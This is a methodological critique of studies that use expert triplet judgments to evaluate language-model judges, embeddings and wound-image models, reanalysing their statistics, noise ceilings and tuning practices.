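Nearly all the mathematics triplets probably received only one expert answer each. The 0.650 in the first row of the table equals the distance between a uniform guess and a unanimous answer, √(1 − √(1/3)), and its reported spread is zero, so the experts' answers to every mathematics triplet were unanimous. The accuracy figures also support this. GPT-4.1 matched the experts on 44.1% of difficult mathematics triplets and Claude Sonnet 4 on 39.7%, which fits 30 and 27 correct answers out of 68. Difficult triplets were 11% of the set, so there were about 620 triplets in total for 640 expert answers.

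The mathematics data have only one answer per triplet, so they give no reliability ceiling, and overconfident predictions can get better Hellinger distances than accurate ones. Suppose experts would split 60/20/20 on a triplet, but only one of them answers it. A measure that predicts 60/20/20 has an average distance of 0.58, while one that assigns probability 1 to the most popular choice gets a better score of 0.40, although its probabilities are wrong.

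GPT-4.1 answered 70.6% of the easy mathematics triplets correctly. If it had given the same answer in all five repeats of each triplet, its average distance would have been 0.29, but the reported average is 0.49. Either its answers varied a lot between repeats or the researchers smoothed them before scoring.

The essay data are better. The reported standard errors are consistent with about 120 triplets, with three or four answers each. The uniform prediction would have a distance of about 0.31 if four teachers guessed on every triplet, and 0.65 if they always agreed. The actual distance was 0.493, so the teachers agreed far more than they would by chance. Even the best predictor of a single teacher's answer would be right about 70% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in some triplets or spread evenly.

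A distance of 0 was also not achievable for essays. Four answers are a small sample, so even a predictor that knew the true probabilities would score between about 0.14 and 0.30. GPT-4.1's 0.374 is therefore closer to the best achievable score than a comparison with 0 suggests.

### Turning similarities into probabilities

Embeddings, BLEU and topic models produce a similarity for each pair, which the researchers had to convert into probabilities. In simplified form, their formula gives the probability that A is the odd one out as the similarity of B and C divided by the sum of all three similarities. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32.

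The formula has no temperature to magnify small differences between similarities. Embedding similarities for texts on the same subject are often all high, so the formula always gives each pair close to one third. An embedding with similarities like those in the example would score 0.632 against single answers if it were right every time, and 0.659 if it were wrong every time. Even if it were always right, it would rank behind BERTopic, which scored 0.619. The ada embedding's distance of 0.650 on mathematics, with a spread that rounds to zero, shows that its predictions hardly varied, so the distance is almost no evidence of whether ada ranked the pairs as the teachers did.

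Two other results suggest that the conversion matters. On essays, BLEU did better than both embeddings in the table. BLEU values are typically close to zero, and the ratios between small values can be large. For example, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005 become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so BLEU can give confident predictions where embeddings can't. Nam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the similarity of each pair directly and converted the ratings with the same formula. The distance on mathematics was 0.624, compared with 0.541 when GPT-4.1 picked the odd one out, even though the two sets of similarities were strongly correlated.

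One further processing method removes the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which spreads the similarities out. If the embeddings had ranked the mathematics pairs well, this should have lowered the distances for those pairs, but they rose to between 0.665 and 0.699. Random picks made with complete confidence would score 0.667, so this is some evidence that the embeddings were close to chance on mathematics. But the method also makes many similarities negative, and the conversion then no longer gives valid probabilities. For example, similarities of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1 would become 3, −1 and −1.

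On essays, another method, described as keeping the top two thirds of the embeddings' principal components (the directions of greatest variation), improved all 16 models. The best reached a distance of 0.415, which the main comparison leaves out. GPT-4.1's reported distance of 0.374 is about 10% lower, and the difference of 0.041 is only slightly larger than its standard error. GPT-4.1's distance also depended on the settings, rising to 0.444 with a higher sampling temperature and to 0.455 with background information in the prompt. The reported 0.374 comes from the setting that did best on the same answers used for scoring.

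The share of triplets that each embedding gets right would settle the matter, because it doesn't depend on how confident the predictions are, but the paper gives these accuracies only for the language models. The next best evidence is in the first version of *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2025), which ranked all pairs by similarity and correlated each measure's ranking with the experts'. Language models answering triplet questions had correlations 9% to 30% higher than the word-overlap and embedding measures. The conversion doesn't affect a rank correlation, so the language models' lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

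The accuracies that the paper does report are far from perfect:

| Judge | Mathematics, easy | Mathematics, difficult | Essays, easy | Essays, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.6% | 44.1% | 69.6% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.4% | 39.7% | 64.6% | 25% |

Chance accuracy is 33%, and the 25% on difficult essay triplets is only 5 right out of 20. The appendix gives different accuracies for mathematics (73.4% and 35% for GPT-4.1), but their standard errors are consistent with 79 easy and 20 difficult triplets, the same numbers as for essays, so those rows may have come from the wrong data. Both models date from 2025 and stronger ones have come out since, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

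### Rewriting, outliers and rankings

Nam and colleagues suspected that embeddings respond to writing style, so they took the two mathematics notes with the lowest average similarity, rewrote both more formally and measured the similarity again. It rose by between 17% and 82% in five embedding models, but changed by only 5% for GPT-4.1 and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The test is suggestive at best, because it covers only one pair, and that pair was the least similar one, so almost any change was likely to raise its score. The rewriting also changed more than style. One original note explains that the number students count is the exponent, which the new version omits, and both new versions use the phrase "10 to the power of". The percentage change is also a poor guide to triplet answers. A rise from 0.20 to 0.36 is 80%, but it changes no odd-one-out answer if all other pairs score above 0.5.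 A better test would rewrite one note in each of a few hundred triplets and count how often the odd one out changes.

The researchers also tried two practical uses for a language model judge. The first was finding outliers, the quarter of notes that experts most often picked as the odd one out. GPT-4.1's own top quarter contained 13 of the 15 outliers on mathematics (87%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 96%) and 13 of the 21 on essay feedback (62%, with an interval of 41% to 79%). Claude Sonnet 4's contained 12 (80%) and 15 (71%). A random quarter would contain 25% on average. These counts are too small to tell the two models apart.

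The second use was ranking pairs of annotators by similarity, which could show whether language models resemble one another more than they resemble teachers. The models' rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.59 to 0.68. Noise in the experts' ranking lowers these correlations, but the models and experts judged the same triplets, so each pair was compared with the same third notes in both rankings, which raises them. The researchers didn't run the embeddings on either task, so it is unclear how much a language model adds over embeddings.

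### One dermatologist and 53 photographs

*Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement* (Kabus, Hindel and colleagues, 2026) studies recessive dystrophic epidermolysis bullosa, a rare genetic disease that causes blisters and wounds that don't heal. Doctors would benefit from finding earlier patients with similar wounds. The data were 53 photographs of 21 patients, with a dermatologist's written description of each wound. A dermatologist also answered 513 random questions about which of two photographs was more similar to a third, the anchor.

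The researchers built two embeddings without using those answers and called the combined system TriDerm. For the text embedding, they had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compare the written descriptions. It answered 68,913 anchored questions, 98% of all possible ones, and they used soft ordinal embedding to turn the answers into a four-dimensional map. For the photographs, they added a small network to DermLIP, a model trained on skin images. The network learns which parts of a wound to emphasise, and it was trained to give two altered versions of a photograph similar embeddings. They then took a weighted average of the distances from the two embeddings.

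| Embedding | Agreement with the dermatologist |
|---|---|
| Text, best existing model (RoBERTa) | 63.7% |
| Text, map from gpt-oss-120b's answers | 67.4% |
| Photographs, best existing model (DermLIP) | 67.9% |
| Photographs, adapted model | 71.6% |
| Both combined | 73.5% |

These figures weight every anchor photograph equally, however many questions it had. If every answer counts equally instead, DermLIP falls to 63.1%, behind another model, DINOv3, at 67.2%. The combined system beats the best existing model by about five points with either weighting.

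The gain from combining text and photographs is much smaller. With each answer weighted equally, agreement rises from 70.2% to 72.3%, or about 11 more correct answers out of 513. This is statistically significant only if the two versions differed on at most about 31 answers. They probably differed on more, since adding the text changes many distances, so the data don't show that combining helps.

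The researchers also seem to have chosen settings on the same 513 answers that they used for the final scores, as they report no separate set for tuning. They gave the photographs a weight of 0.7 in the combination because the vision model had performed better. The number of dimensions may have the same problem:

| Dimensions of the text map | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 62.6% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 64.2% | 64.9% |

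Kabus and colleagues attribute the lower scores above four dimensions to overfitting to errors in the language model's answers. This is unlikely, because even the six-dimensional map has more than 200 answers per coordinate. The standard error of each score is about two points, so the higher score at four dimensions may be due to chance. The five scores average 64.8%, only about a point above RoBERTa's score.

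The paper also gives the margin in soft ordinal embedding as zero, which means that shrinking the map is enough to lower the loss. The map evidently kept some useful structure, perhaps because the researchers stopped after 50 passes through the data. If the printed margin is correct, the result depends partly on when they stopped.

More answers from the language model gave better maps. Agreement was 55.2% with 0.1% of the answers (about 69), 62.6% with 1%, 63.6% with 10% (about 6,900) and 67.4% with all of them (about 69,000). By the 2 × nd log n rule, about 1,700 error-free answers should be enough for 53 items in four dimensions, so the last increase in answers improved agreement more than the rule would suggest. Noisy answers or chance could explain this.

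The choice of language model made a similar difference. Maps from the smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 61.7%, and those from MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, reached 61.1%. Kabus and colleagues conclude that general reasoning matters more than medical training. But gpt-oss-120b is much larger than MedGemma, and three models aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of general reasoning.

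The study's main limitation is that a single dermatologist answered the questions, presumably once each. If the dermatologist would repeat 80% of the answers when asked again, the ceiling for predicting them would lie between 80% and 89%, and the model's 73.5% would be fairly close. If the figure were 95%, the model would be far below the ceiling. Repeating a hundred questions would show which is the case. The written descriptions also came from a dermatologist, and if it was the same person, the text embedding may match that person's judgments better than a colleague's.

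Comparing models with a single expert can be misleading. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) measured how far apart three human experts and four language models were when they rated research ideas on several criteria. Two of the experts were close to GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The third was close to Gemini 3.1 Pro and far from everyone else, including the other experts. Gemini would have been the best judge in a study with only the third expert, and the worst in a study with either of the others. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the experts used the rating scale. Triplet questions would avoid those differences, but experts can also differ in their choices.

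### What agreement with experts licenses

A study with one answer per question can still rank similarity measures without a noise ceiling, because disagreement among experts lowers every measure's accuracy. If two embeddings give different predictions on 30% of triplets and one is truly five percentage points more accurate, it takes about 940 expert answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the teachers' pay rate, those answers would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000. Any tuning would need a separate set of answers.

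In triage, a model handles some cases and passes the rest to an expert. A reviewer who read only the 15 mathematics notes that GPT-4.1 flagged out of 60 would find 13 of the 15 outliers, but the same approach on essays would miss 8 of the 21 outliers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a miss is. The difference between easy and difficult triplets is harder to use, because the experts rated difficulty while answering. Triage requires a signal that is available before any expert looks, such as how often the model's repeated answers agree. The researcher then has to check how accurate the model is on the cases it would keep.

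The practical use of the wound embeddings is to retrieve the most similar earlier cases, which random triplets test poorly. With 53 photographs, only about 4 of the 513 questions would compare two of the anchor's five nearest neighbours, the photographs a doctor would see. A study of retrieval should ask the expert about the photographs that each embedding ranks highest. It should also use photographs of new patients, because the researchers tested the image network on the same 53 photographs they trained it on.

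Replacing experts with a model requires the strongest evidence, because the model has to agree with experts as well as they agree with one another. Testing this requires several experts to answer the same triplets. For each expert, the researcher calculates how often that person and the model each match the majority of the other experts. The essay data have enough answers per triplet for this test, but the mathematics and wound data don't.

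A model that passes may only be matching the larger group of experts. On a panel of six landscapers and four taxonomists, a model that sorts trees by use would match the majority better than any taxonomist does. Running the test within each group as well would reveal this.

A model can also match experts for the wrong reasons. Medin and colleagues point out that wood ticks have a category very close to the human concept of a mammal, although they recognise mammals by detecting butyric acid. A language model might agree with teachers because notes with unusual ideas are also unusually long. To rule that out, the test needs triplets in which the longest note isn't the one with the most different idea.
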